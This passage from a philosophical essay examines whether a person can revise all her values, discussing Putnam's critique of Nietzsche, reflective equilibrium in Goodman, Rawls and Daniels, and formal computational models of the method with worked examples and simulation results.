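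Putnam thinks people can find fault with their own tradition, though step 5 can seem to rule this out. In his view, someone who argues that everyone should have freedom of speech is asking, from within a tradition, which parts of it to recommend to others. She can also ask which parts are inferior to what other traditions offer or to the best that people in her own might achieve. He thinks it is silly to ask whether a whole way of life is right or wrong, his own included, because a real question needs a context and a point, but he sees nothing silly in asking about a particular feature. On this view, Ingrid can sensibly ask about L, and later about F and H, but not about everything she values at once.

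Still, a tradition may not settle the questions that people ask within it. In the nineteenth century, both American defenders of slavery and abolitionists quoted the Bible, and each side gave some parts of that tradition authority over others. Abolitionists could condemn slavery in a way consistent with Putnam's advice, but an undecided reader could not have learned from that advice alone which parts should prevail.

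Putnam seems to have wanted more than this. He ends the book by asking whether the dialogue about rationality and morality has an ideal end point, and suggests that we assume some ideal truth as a limit even when we speak of different conceptions of rationality. Lilla finds this confused, and asks how it can matter where the dialogue ends if Putnam has really given up looking for foundations. It matters because Putnam wants to call some moralities better than others, and without an ideal end point "better" might mean only "better by the standards we have now".

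Bergström has a more specific doubt. On Putnam's theory of truth at the time, moral claims could be true only if reasoning in ideal conditions led everyone to the same ones, and Bergström objects that Putnam hasn't shown it would. Ingrid and the member of the sect might each reason perfectly from where they started and still disagree, in which case neither would have found a moral truth. According to *Truth, Pragmatism and Morality* (2013), Putnam's ethics is better understood as pragmatism than as moral realism, and reason may arrive at moral ideas under the influence of human nature and vital needs. If people's needs are similar enough, they might agree about a good deal. But this is a claim about people, and reasoning within a tradition doesn't by itself guarantee agreement.

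### Nietzsche's revaluation

Putnam directs the last step of the objection at Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900), who announced a "revaluation of all values". In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche says that ancient nobles called themselves good and the people beneath them bad, and that the weak resented this and came to call the nobles evil and their own humility good. He thought Christian morality descended from this reversal. Putnam accuses him of claiming a better morality than the whole tradition, when he could only take some of its values out of context and arbitrarily ignore others.

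Whether this is fair depends on the standard by which Nietzsche judged morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, he thinks that many moralities, including Christian and Kantian ones, misunderstand human agency, but his basic objection is to the values these moralities promote, and he would object to those even if the moralities made no such mistake. So besides a standard for judging beliefs, he needs one for judging values, and his books contain at least three.

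Nietzsche judges a morality by whether it helps or hinders the highest types of human being. In the preface to the *Genealogy* he wonders whether morality might be to blame if humanity never attains the power and splendour it is capable of. He admires Homer's heroes, the Roman nobility, the Renaissance and Goethe, all from the European past. His standard is therefore inherited, although much of it is older than Christianity.

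Nietzsche also asks whether people can affirm life. In *The Gay Science* (1882), he imagines a demon who tells you that you will live your life again countless times, the same in every detail, and asks whether you would despair or rejoice. This test is more original than the first standard, but he later said that Heraclitus might have taught that everything recurs and that the Stoics show traces of the idea, and he connected affirmation with the Greek god Dionysus.

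Truthfulness is the most obviously inherited of the three. Nietzsche himself thinks the scientific conscience developed out of the Christian one, with its practice of confession, and that even godless scholars owe their faith in truth to Plato and Christianity. In the preface to *Daybreak*, he says he withdraws his trust in morality for moral reasons.

Putnam is right, then, that Nietzsche judged the tradition by parts of it, but it is less clear that Nietzsche thought he was doing otherwise. In *Twilight of the Idols* he argues that nobody could judge the value of life without a position outside life, which no living person has. Putnam's objection applies much the same thought to morality. In *The Gay Science* Nietzsche says that examining European moral prejudices would require a position outside European morality, but he immediately asks whether anyone can reach one.

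The charge of arbitrariness is harder to sustain, because Nietzsche counts many things as reasons. He appeals to truthfulness when he attacks belief in God, and to the flourishing of higher types when he attacks pity. If "all values" means every value eventually, his revision is piecemeal, and he always has other values to judge by.

Nietzsche has more difficulty justifying his choice of standards. He needs a reason why the flourishing of a few should matter more than the suffering of many. Mercy is as much a part of his inheritance as Homer is, and someone who kept mercy and truthfulness could build a quite different morality from the same materials. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche remarks that the decisive objection to Christianity is now taste and no longer reasons. If this taste is only a reaction, Putnam's word "arbitrary" fits his choice. If it expresses something Nietzsche values,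 the choice isn't arbitrary for him, but it still gives a Christian no reason to agree.

A lot also depends on how much "the tradition" includes. If it means only Christian morality, Nietzsche could draw on the Greeks to leave it. If it includes Homer, the Gospels, Goethe and everyone who has argued with them, he never left it, and perhaps nobody could. But a tradition that broad could support almost any morality, including his, so advice to stay inside it rules out very little. Putnam needs the broad sense to make step 5 convincing, and a narrower one to say that Nietzsche was wrong to try to leave.

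A defender of Putnam could reply that Nietzsche's mistake was to misdescribe what he was doing. Someone who admits to keeping truthfulness and discarding pity can expect to be asked why, but he may not notice that he owes an answer if he says he has discarded everything. This would be a fair criticism of anyone who claims to start afresh, including Ingrid if she judged value systems by how seldom they conflict and thought this involved no values. But it applies only to that claim and leaves open how radical a person's new morality can be.

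### Whether epistemic values bring moral values with them

Suppose Putnam is right that Ingrid must keep some epistemic values, because without them she could not compare value systems or tell whether she had contradicted herself. She might accept this and still hope to replace all her moral values at once, including L, F and H. That would probably satisfy most people who want to start their moral lives afresh, though it wouldn't strictly be wholesale revision.

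Nothing in the first three steps rules out this plan. To be coherent, she must reject a system that requires her both to move her brother up the list and to leave him where he is. But coherence doesn't favour mercy over revenge, since people can pursue either one consistently. So the plan may disappoint her. Epistemic values would probably leave her with many candidates, and if she has kept no other values, she can only pick one arbitrarily.

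Putnam also makes a claim that would connect the two kinds of value. He thinks coherence, simplicity and the rest are part of our idea of human flourishing, and that an idea of the good guides the search for a better conception of rationality, as it guides any activity that rises above mere inclination or obsession. Conant presents this as one of the main arguments of *Realism With a Human Face*, a 1990 collection of Putnam's essays, in his introduction to the book. On Conant's interpretation, objectivity and truth make sense as values only within an overall ideal of human flourishing, and philosophers who try to detach them from that ideal end up undermining them.

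If this means that people value coherence because they think it belongs to a good life, it may often be true. But an idea of the good need not be a moral one. A recluse might think that the best life consists of understanding prime numbers and have no interest in other people. People can also value one part of an ideal without accepting the rest. Some people, for example, love exercise but neglect the rest of their health. The super-Benthamites are an awkward example for Putnam because they have kept many epistemic values but given up honesty as we understand it. They still need evidence and consistent theories to find out what produces the most pleasure. Putnam can say that they describe human life inadequately, but he judges adequacy partly by what we care about.

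Honesty has the best chance of surviving among Ingrid's three values. She can't inquire very well if she deceives herself, so someone who values truth has a reason to be honest with herself. That reason doesn't extend very far to honesty with other people. A successful swindler may be scrupulous about evidence, because he has to know what his victims believe. Ingrid learns most of what she knows from others, so she has a reason to want them to be honest with her, and perhaps to be honest in return so that they keep talking to her. But this makes honesty a means, and H was a final value.

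Putnam could still appeal to the comparison between the two kinds of value. He calls justification, coherence, simplicity and truth "companions" in guilt with goodness and kindness, because no exact method governs any of them. If coherence can be objective without such a method, the lack of one doesn't show that kindness isn't objective. This seems correct, and it removes a common argument against objective moral values. But it doesn't show that there are any, or that an agent has to keep one. The two kinds of value also differ in that people have to rely on coherence to argue that it doesn't matter, whereas they can argue against loyalty or mercy without being loyal or merciful.

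## Reflective equilibrium as a method of selecting values

Epistemic values alone leave Ingrid with too many candidates. Reflective equilibrium narrows the choice by adding her own moral judgements. She looks for principles that fit those judgements, and where the two conflict she changes one or the other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Part of its appeal, according to Carl Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), is that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to appeal to human judgement of some kind. People who use the method admit that they rely on values from the start, so Putnam's objection to those who claim otherwise doesn't apply to them. But it isn't obvious how far the method could take Ingrid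 from her present values.

### Goodman on rules and inferences

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method, though not under this name, in "The New Riddle of Induction" (1955). His subject was induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume had said that people predict the future from past regularities out of habit. Critics objected that this explains where predictions come from but not what justifies them. Ingrid's doubts began in a similar way, since she could say where L, F and H came from but not why she should keep them. Goodman thought the critics drew too sharp a line between describing a practice and justifying it.

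Goodman begins with deduction. People justify a deductive argument by showing that it follows valid rules, and they justify the rules by their agreement with the arguments people actually make and accept. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they don't want to change. Goodman admits that this looks circular, but he calls the circle virtuous because he thinks agreement between rules and inferences is the only justification either needs. He thinks the same is true of induction.

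A rule can sometimes override accepted practice. Goodman compares the search for rules to the search for a definition. A good definition of "tree" has to cover the things everyone calls trees, and people can then use it to decide doubtful cases. But they sometimes accept a useful definition that conflicts with common usage, such as a definition of "fish" that excludes whales.

The comparison with values is imperfect. People agree about most simple inferences, so the accepted practice is fairly clear, but they disagree a good deal about what they owe their relatives. It is also hard to stop making inferences, even for someone who doubts them, whereas Ingrid could stop being loyal to her family and still think well. So even if Goodman has shown that people may rely on logic without a further foundation, Ingrid needs a separate argument to say the same about L.

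### Rawls on considered judgements

John Rawls had already compared ethics to inductive logic in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951). He wants a reasonable way of deciding between people's conflicting interests, and starts by describing competent moral judges. They have at least normal intelligence, know ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, try to allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Rawls deliberately doesn't define competence by the principles judges accept. He wants to use the fact that competent judges seem to follow a principle as evidence for it, which would be circular if he had called them competent for following it. He says ideologies break this rule by claiming that only a certain race, class or institution can know what is just.

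Rawls then selects the judgements that these people are most likely to get right. In the 1951 paper, a considered judgement concerns a real conflict of interests. The judge has looked into the facts, has given everyone concerned a chance to speak, and feels certain. Nobody will punish her for her verdict, and she doesn't stand to gain by it. Other competent judges reach the same verdict in similar cases. She doesn't reach her verdict by consciously applying a moral principle, because people can't honestly test a principle against verdicts they reached by applying it.

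These conditions are sensible, but they would not affect Ingrid's three values equally. Suppose her brother is sleeping on her sofa. She will get her living room back if he gets the flat, so her judgement that he should move up the list doesn't count. People often show loyalty in cases like this, where they have a stake in what happens to someone close to them. Ingrid could use judgements about other families instead, such as that a colleague was right to take in his sister. Still, more judgements would probably support F than L at the start of the process. This matters more for someone choosing a whole value system than for Rawls, who was looking for principles of justice.

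The next step is to find what Rawls calls an explication, a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently to the same verdicts as the judges. He gives four reasons for accepting such principles. They capture the verdicts of people who are likely to judge well. Competent judges may come to accept them after open discussion. They may settle cases that had puzzled everyone. Sometimes, when a principle conflicts with a judgement, people decide that the judgement was wrong. For example, people often blame a man for a trait he could not have changed even if he had wanted to. When reminded of the rule against blaming people for such traits, they may keep the rule and withdraw the blame. Rawls would like people to find a bias or false belief that explains the mistake, but he doesn't require it.

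Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and relaxed the conditions for considered judgements, which are now those people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. People can set aside judgements they made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain. In a later paper, Rawls added that considered judgements can be at any level of generality. So Ingrid could include "Officials should be impartial" along with her verdicts on particular flats.

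In the 1971 book he also contrasts ethics with physics. An astronomer who dislikes an accurate theory of the planets can't change their motion, but a person who learns which principles lie behind her moral judgements may decide to change those judgements, even if the principles fit them perfectly. If Ingrid discovered that she had always sided with whichever applicant spoke most like her, she would have an accurate account of her judgements and a good reason to revise them.

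### The method applied to loyalty, fairness and honesty

Suppose Ingrid tries the method. She continues to hold L, F and H, because the method would otherwise have nothing to work on, but she resolves to give up any of them if she finds a good enough reason.

1. She collects her considered judgements. A landlord who turns a family away because of its surname acts wrongly. A man should visit his dying father even if a stranger in the next ward has no visitors. An official who is related to an applicant should say so. She leaves out her verdict on her brother's flat because of the sofa.
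2. She proposes a principle that might explain these judgements, which is that everyone should give all people's claims the same weight.
3. She looks for conflicts and finds one. If the man gave both patients' claims the same weight, he would have no special reason to visit his father.
4. She adjusts one side or the other. She is much surer about the father than about the principle, so she limits the principle to people acting in a public role.
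5. She brings in background theories. If historians found that housing lists break down once officials favour their relatives, this would support the limited principle. If psychologists found that children do badly without adults who put them first, this would support keeping L at home.
6. She tries the new principle on other cases, such as a teacher who has to mark her own daughter's exam, and repeats the process whenever a case doesn't fit.

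She reaches equilibrium when she has no more adjustments to make. In this version, she applies F at work, L at home and H in both places, and her brother stays where he is on the list. She already lived more or less like this, but she can now explain why. She has kept all three values, and the only change to her value system is that the relations between them are clearer. If she had been surer of the principle at the fourth step, she would have given up the judgement about the father, and after several decisions like that she might have had no reason to keep L.

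Rawls calls the result a narrow reflective equilibrium if Ingrid considers only principles that roughly match her existing judgements and merely smooths out some irregularities. To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, she would have to consider every principle she could plausibly adjust her judgements to fit, and all the philosophical arguments for and against each one. He doubts that anyone can do this. In practice people compare a few familiar theories, as he does in his book when he argues for his own theory of justice.

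Norman Daniels developed the wide version of reflective equilibrium in "Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics" (1979). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants coherence among considered moral judgements, moral principles and background theories, whether moral or scientific. To prevent people from counting the same judgement twice, he also requires the background theories to support the principles for reasons that are at least partly independent of the considered judgements.

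Ingrid would break this rule if she defended her principle about public roles with the theory that favouring relatives corrupts an office, and her only evidence for the theory was her judgement that officials shouldn't favour relatives. The theory would then add no support to the principle. It would add some if she had learned from court records that officials in offices that allow favouritism also tend to take bribes. Daniels compares the rule to the way scientists distinguish laws of nature from accidental patterns, by checking whether a generalisation fits with other theories. The philosopher Michael DePaul thinks the rule is unnecessary, because someone who invents background theories to suit her moral judgements isn't following the method anyway, and because people can expose an accidental pattern by considering enough cases. His first point is true of deliberate cheating, but people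 can also count a judgement twice without noticing.

Background theories are the most likely source of surprise in this process, since Ingrid didn't choose them to fit L, F or H. But some of them involve values. Daniels's examples are Rawls's theories of what a person is and what role morality plays in society, and someone devoted to honour would probably dispute both.

### A formal model of the method

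Defenders of the method have rarely said exactly what counts as a good fit, or how much the fit must improve to justify giving up a judgement. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) describe a model that lets a computer calculate both. They model narrow equilibrium but suggest ways to add background theories.

A topic is a fixed pool of sentences, which includes the negation of every sentence in it, together with a list of valid arguments that connect them. Let N be the number of sentence-negation pairs. An agent's commitments C are the sentences it accepts. It never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but its commitments may conflict in less obvious ways. Its initial commitments are C₀. A theory T is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, called its principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

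The model scores a combination of commitments and theory on three measures. Each has the form 1 − x², where x depends on the measure and a perfect score is 1.

- Account is how well the theory covers the commitments. Count 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory entails although the agent has no view on it. Then x is the total divided by N.
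- Systematicity is how much the theory covers with few principles. Here x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with no principles scores 0.
- Faithfulness is how much of its starting point the agent keeps. Here x is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or now denies, divided by N. New commitments cost nothing.

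The overall score, which the paper calls the achievement function, is

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the weights α_A, α_S and α_F are at least 0 and add up to 1. A combination of commitments and theory is a global optimum if no other combination has a higher score, given C₀. It is a reflective equilibrium if it is also consistent, and a full reflective equilibrium if, besides being a global optimum, the theory entails all of the commitments and nothing else.

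The agent adjusts its views as follows:

1. Start with the initial commitments C₀ and any theory.
2. Keep the commitments fixed and adopt the consistent theory that gives the highest Z. If several theories tie, keep the current one if it is among them, and otherwise take one at random.
3. Keep the theory fixed and adopt the commitments that give the highest Z, treating ties in the same way.
4. Stop if neither the theory nor the commitments changed. Otherwise go back to step 2.

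This process always ends, because the score never falls and there are finitely many combinations. It doesn't always end at a global optimum, because the agent changes only one side at a time. But it did in 95% of the 500 cases in which Beisbart and colleagues chose the initial commitments at random.

The steps can be much bigger than Goodman's small adjustments. With seven pairs of sentences and three options for each (accept, deny or have no view), there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments, all of which are candidates in step 3. An agent could in principle replace every commitment in one step, but this would not be a wholesale revision in the strict sense, because it would still judge the change by its theory and C₀. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that one could make the process more gradual by allowing only one commitment to change at a time.

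### Ingrid's five judgements

One of the paper's examples uses seven sentences with no stated meanings. Their logical relations fit this version of Ingrid's case. Two of the sentences are rival principles, "Always put family first" and "Always put the greatest need first". The other five are judgements that Ingrid accepts at the start.

| Ingrid's judgement | Family first | Greatest need first |
|---|---|---|
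| She should go to her brother's wedding. | Agrees | Silent |
| She should move her brother up the list. | Agrees | Disagrees |
| She should visit her sick aunt. | Agrees | Agrees |
| Her spare bed should go to a homeless stranger and not to her cousin. | Disagrees | Agrees |
| She should send money to flood victims. | Silent | Agrees |

The paper sets the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. If Ingrid's theory contains only the principle of greatest need, account and systematicity together contribute about 0.852 to her score. Adding the wedding as a second principle makes the theory less systematic but lets it cover more of her judgements, and the figure rises to 0.870. Faithfulness is the same either way, so she adopts both principles. She then adjusts her judgements to the theory and decides that her brother should not move up the list.

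Ingrid's judgements are now closer to her theory, so a small gap between them matters less. She can raise the figure from 0.889 to 0.893 by removing the wedding from her principles. Her theory then no longer explains her judgement about the wedding. Giving up that judgement gains 0.0071 in account and loses 0.0061 in faithfulness, so she gives it up. The process stops there, and she no longer has a view on whether to go to her brother's wedding.

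The margin is very small. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, she would still think she should go. Many people would find it odd to give up a judgement about a brother's wedding because a theory doesn't mention weddings. The model doesn't represent how sure she is of each judgement. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a feature would be easy to add. She could then keep her judgement about the wedding if she were very sure of it.

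There is also a tie at the beginning, between the theory Ingrid adopted and "family first" with the flood victims as a second principle. If the computer had happened to pick "family first", she would have ended up putting her family first, moving her brother up the list, and having no view about the flood victims. The two value systems are quite different, and nothing in her starting point favours either, so her selection is arbitrary here even though her standard includes her old judgements. One different judgement would have broken the tie. If she had thought at the start that her cousin should get the spare bed, "family first" would have been the only global optimum.

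### How much the old judgements should count

The weights also determine whether a wholesale change can score higher than a moderate one. Suppose Ingrid compares two possible outcomes. In the first, she keeps much of what she believed and puts it in better order. In the second, she replaces almost all of it. The scores on the three measures are invented.

| End point | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Z with weights 0.45, 0.5, 0.05 |
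|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate revision | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.745 |
| Wholesale revision | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.695 | about 0.91 |

For example, the moderate revision's total with the first set of weights is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.78. It wins with these weights and clearly loses with the second set, although neither value system has changed.

Suppose faithfulness has weight f, and the rest is divided equally between account and systematicity. The moderate revision then scores 0.75(1 − f) + 0.8f, and the wholesale one scores 0.95(1 − f) + 0.1f. The wholesale revision scores higher if f is below 2/9, or about 22%.

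The faithfulness scores understate how many judgements are lost, because the formula squares the proportion lost. If Ingrid began with a view on each of 100 questions, a score of 0.1 would mean that she had given up about 95 of those views. Even the moderate revision, with a score of 0.8, is fairly drastic, since she would have given up about 45.

If faithfulness has no weight, Ingrid's old judgements make no difference to which end point is best. If {D, M, K} and the system of honour, self-reliance and revenge both score 0.95 for account and 0.95 for systematicity, they tie whatever the other two weights are, and she has to pick one arbitrarily. The formulas also give a perfect score to any single principle if the agent accepts exactly what follows from it, so "Always take revenge", "Never take revenge" and "Never wear green" would all score 1. Beisbart and colleagues accept that being systematic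 involves more than having few principles, and a better measure might rank a principle that covers many cases above one that is only about clothes. But that measure would not rank mercy above revenge if the two covered equally many cases.

Without the weight on old judgements, the method would therefore test only coherence and simplicity. Beisbart and colleagues mention two reasons for giving these judgements some weight. First, a person's initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, though philosophers dispute this. Second, someone who moves too far from her initial commitments may have changed the subject. If Ingrid began by asking what she owes to other people and ended with a simple, coherent theory of chess, she would not have answered her question. The second reason seems right, but it supports only a low weight, because someone can move far from her commitments without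 changing the subject. A person devoted to revenge still has a view about how to treat other people, even if it is a bad one.

Beisbart and colleagues don't say what the weights should be. They think defenders of the method might claim that it requires particular weights, that the weights depend on the topic, or that each agent may set its own. They admit that the last option could make the method seem quite arbitrary. For Ingrid, setting the weights would be a value judgement, as it was with Pettigrew's weights for present and future selves. She might give faithfulness only 5% because she distrusts her upbringing, and she couldn't use the calculation to check whether that distrust was justified.

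### Whether the method is too conservative

Richard Brandt argued in 1985 that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. If people begin with what they already think and change it only to make it fit together, they will probably end up near where they began. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, and that the debate was premature because nobody had specified them. This is a fair defense of the method in general, but a defender who wants to use it has to specify the weights.

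Rawls's rule of discarding hesitant judgements at the start can make the method more conservative than it needs to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels, without much confidence, that liberty and equality matter. If he follows the rule, he loses the judgements that could have changed his mind. Joseph Raz objected in 1982 that a lack of confidence makes a judgement more likely to fail later but isn't a reason to exclude it in advance. His objection matters to anyone who hopes to acquire new values, since people are often unsure of a value when they first feel drawn to it. If Ingrid only half believes that mercy matters more than equal treatment, she should at least be able to see which principles would support that belief.

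Rawls says that in the wide version of the method, a person's sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift". He treats even his firmest convictions, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, as only "provisional fixed points". Catherine Elgin, who has developed the method in epistemology, thinks people should keep their initial commitments unless they have a reason to give them up. But she allows that something they had no initial inclination to believe can sometimes overturn those commitments.

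In *Balance and Refinement* (1993), DePaul defends the most radical version of the method. He argues that a person may reject her initial moral beliefs and come to hold new ones that are discontinuous with them. For example, she might undergo a moral conversion after becoming convinced of Marx's or Nietzsche's view of the world. DePaul contrasts this version with a conservative one he considers dominant, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Rawls and Daniels are closer to the radical version than he suggests.

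A conversion of this kind differs from the chain of replacements that took Ingrid from {L, F, H} to {D, M, K}, where values she already held supported each new one. Suppose instead that she reads Nietzsche and honour begins to seem important to her, although nothing in L, F or H supports it. This becomes one of her considered judgements. She looks for principles that fit it, starts to find mercy servile, and keeps adjusting until hardly any of her old values are left. On DePaul's view, she may have followed the method correctly throughout.

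It is less clear that Ingrid had a reason to begin changing her values. An argument or theory can change an equilibrium only by changing the judgements of the person considering it. If Nietzsche won her over by appealing to something she already valued, such as truthfulness, she revised her values piecemeal. If honour simply came to seem important to her, her old values gave her no reason to adopt it. Only her new values support it now, and someone who values obedience could defend it in the same way.

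A defender of DePaul could answer that people don't always need an old belief to support a new one. Someone who sees a red car has a reason to believe that it is red, whatever she believed before. Perhaps Ingrid saw that honour was worth having, and seeing it was her reason. This is a good answer if there are moral truths and people can perceive them. If there aren't, it is hard to distinguish seeing that honour matters from merely starting to care about it. Feeling certain doesn't help, because Ullmann-Margalit's converts feel sure that their old lives were wrong, whatever caused the change.

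The method does at least give Ingrid some ways to check a conversion. She can ask whether she was frightened, exhausted, or hoping to please someone when her judgement changed, and she can look for the best arguments on the other side. The recruit whom a sect rewards for obedience would fail these checks while the rewards continue. He might pass them years later, when he is calm, has nothing to gain, and still thinks obedience matters most.

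If Ingrid may revise any judgement, principle or background theory, she can't tell which to revise just from the instruction to make them fit. Peter Singer has called the wide version "close to vacuous" for reasons like this. Its defenders respond to each new criticism by adding it to the theories that people should consider, so it becomes hard to say what the method excludes. T. M. Scanlon admits that the charge is largely correct, but he says the method does exclude two ideas, that people can single out some class of judgements or principles in advance as justified on another basis, and that they can leave any class of considered judgements out of the process.

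Scanlon's two exclusions also limit how an agent can revise all her values. Someone who hoped, like Descartes, to find a few certain principles first and build everything else on them would break the first rule. Someone who suspended all her values at once would break the second, because she would leave out every moral judgement she had. Reflective equilibrium can therefore lead an agent to an entirely new value system, but she can't begin with no values. In *Reflective equilibrium*, the introduction to a recent collection of papers, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) likewise say that a person starts with her initial views on a subject and tries to systematise them.

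Rawls left open whether each person can reach only one equilibrium. He thought the result might depend on the judgements a person starts with or on the course her reflection takes. Different people may also reach different equilibria. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found that the members of a simulated community seldom agreed on a few equilibria. Suppose Ingrid considers everything she can and finds two equilibria that suit her equally well. In one she keeps F at work and L at home, and in the other she lives by {D, M, K}. She will have to pick one arbitrarily. But she has reasons to want either and would much prefer both to a life of revenge, so she is in nearly the same position as a shopper picking between two good tins of soup.

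## Whether coherence is enough to justify the values selected

Suppose Ingrid settles on the equilibrium in which she applies F at work, L at home and H in both places. Her judgements and principles now fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this takes more than consistency, because some of her views must also support or explain others. But critics of the method think she could achieve this and still have no good reason to live by the result.

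### Whether the starting judgements have any credibility

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked whether one coherent set of fictions is supposed to be better than another. He thought coherence gives people a reason to accept their beliefs only if some of those beliefs are credible on other grounds, for instance because they report observations. In his view, firm conviction doesn't make a moral judgement credible, because people's convictions depend so much on their parents, teachers and friends.

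The philosopher C. I. Lewis had made the general point in 1946, using the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose a file is in one of ten cabinets, each equally likely, and several of Ingrid's colleagues independently say it is in the third. If they are guessing, each has a 10% chance of being right, and the probability that the file is there stays at 10% however many of them agree. Now suppose each has a 30% chance of being right and is equally likely to name any of the wrong cabinets. The probability is then 30% after one report, about 62% after two that agree, and about 86% after three. So agreement raises the probability only if each report is more reliable than a guess. It also adds nothing if the colleagues copied their story from each other. Ingrid's moral judgements may have a similar problem, since most of them come from one family in one town.

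In "Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium" (1974), Peter Singer suggested that people's particular moral judgements might all derive from abandoned religions, warped views of sex, or customs that groups once needed to survive. In that case, he thought, it would be best to forget those judgements and start again from moral axioms as close to self-evident as possible.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), imagine someone whose considered judgements include the view that people are occasionally required to kill at random. He could follow the method of reflective equilibrium without making a mistake and still hold this view at the end. Kelly and McGrath think he would be unreasonable to believe it. One could require people to start only from judgements they are already justified in holding, but then most of the justification would come from whatever made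 those judgements reasonable, and the method would merely organise them.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that every method, including Singer's, has to start from something. Somebody has to judge that an axiom is self-evident, and the man who believes in random killing may find his principle as evident as Singer finds any axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who use reflective equilibrium don't need a theory of why some beliefs have special authority, since they leave every belief open to revision. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, would drop Rawls's conditions on considered judgements. They think the method becomes stronger if people examine their doubtful commitments during the process instead of throwing them out beforehand.

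Norman Daniels added a comparison with perception. People can now explain why eyesight is usually reliable, but they relied on their eyes to work out the explanation. Ethics may one day have a similar account of why some moral judgements are reliable, and Daniels thought it premature to demand one at the outset.

These replies show that Ingrid does nothing unusual when she starts from L, F and H, but they don't show that these are good places to start. If her judgements have no more credibility than guesses about a filing cabinet, making them agree won't help. Some defenders of the method accept this. Baumberger and Brun say that a coherent position is a reflective equilibrium only if enough of its commitments also have some credibility that doesn't come from their coherence. This seems right, but it means that coherence is only part of what justifies the result.

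### Whether people end up in the same place

A second objection, also from Singer's 1974 paper, is that people who start from different judgements may finish in different equilibria. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example based on an article by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. An agent judges that a bystander may divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but that a bystander on a bridge must not push a fat man in front of it to save the five. The agent also judges that a judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. Most of these judgements fit the principle that people must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. When Freivogel ran the example through Beisbart and colleagues' formal model, the agent adopted this principle and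 decided that the bystander must not divert the trolley after all.

Singer revises in the other direction. He keeps the judgement that the bystander may divert the trolley and rejects the judgement that it is wrong to push the fat man, because five deaths are worse than one. Both sets of views are coherent.

Freivogel wanted to know how often this happens. His main simulations used seven sentences with no content, along with their negations. A computer generated 13,000 random sets of logical links among them and drew two random collections of initial commitments for each set, making 26,000 starting points. About half of these (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium, the most demanding kind in the model. Freivogel counted only these outcomes, arguing that critics can't fairly blame the method for results that fall short of its own standard.

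| What Freivogel measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting points with a full equilibrium that led to only one | 10,440 of 13,621 (77%) |
| Pairs of starting points, each leading to only one, that led to the same one | 648 of 2,444 (27%) |
| Pairs that were compatible at the start | 7% |
| Pairs that were compatible at the end | 31% |

Two positions are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Reflection brought the agents closer together, but more than two thirds of the pairs were still incompatible afterward. Nearly a quarter of the starting points in the first row led to more than one full equilibrium, depending on how the computer broke ties.

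Some critics claim that the method allows people to justify anything. To test this, Freivogel generated 30 more sets of links and started agents from every possible position. In a typical set, the 870 starting positions that led to a full equilibrium led to only 22 different ones, so the method excludes a great deal. However, in all 30 sets, every sentence belonged to some full equilibrium and its negation belonged to another. If Ingrid's topic is anything like these, someone using the same method from a different starting point could reach the opposite of whatever she concludes about her brother's flat.

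Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran a larger study. They combined four versions of the model with 36 ways of weighting its three measures, and used topics of six to nine sentences with their negations, which gave 576,000 setups. In 58% of these, two or more outcomes tied for the best score. This figure isn't directly comparable with Freivogel's earlier figure, because it includes outcomes that an agent's step-by-step adjustments might never reach. Ties were most common when the initial commitments had little weight. In the original version of the model, with the weight on account at 0.1, the average number of best outcomes rose from about 2 to about 27 as weight moved from faithfulness to systematicity. Full equilibria were also much rarer than in the earlier study, where Freivogel had chosen the weights to produce them. Across all the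 weightings, only about 9% of the original version's end points were full equilibria.

Two of the four versions score each measure as 1 − x instead of 1 − x², since there is no particular reason to use the square. Freivogel and Cacean prove that, under this scoring, the theory in a best outcome always fits the commitments perfectly if account has more weight than faithfulness, while the agent keeps all its initial commitments if faithfulness has more weight. When the two weights are nearly equal, a tiny change in them could therefore take the agent from keeping all its initial commitments to giving some up.

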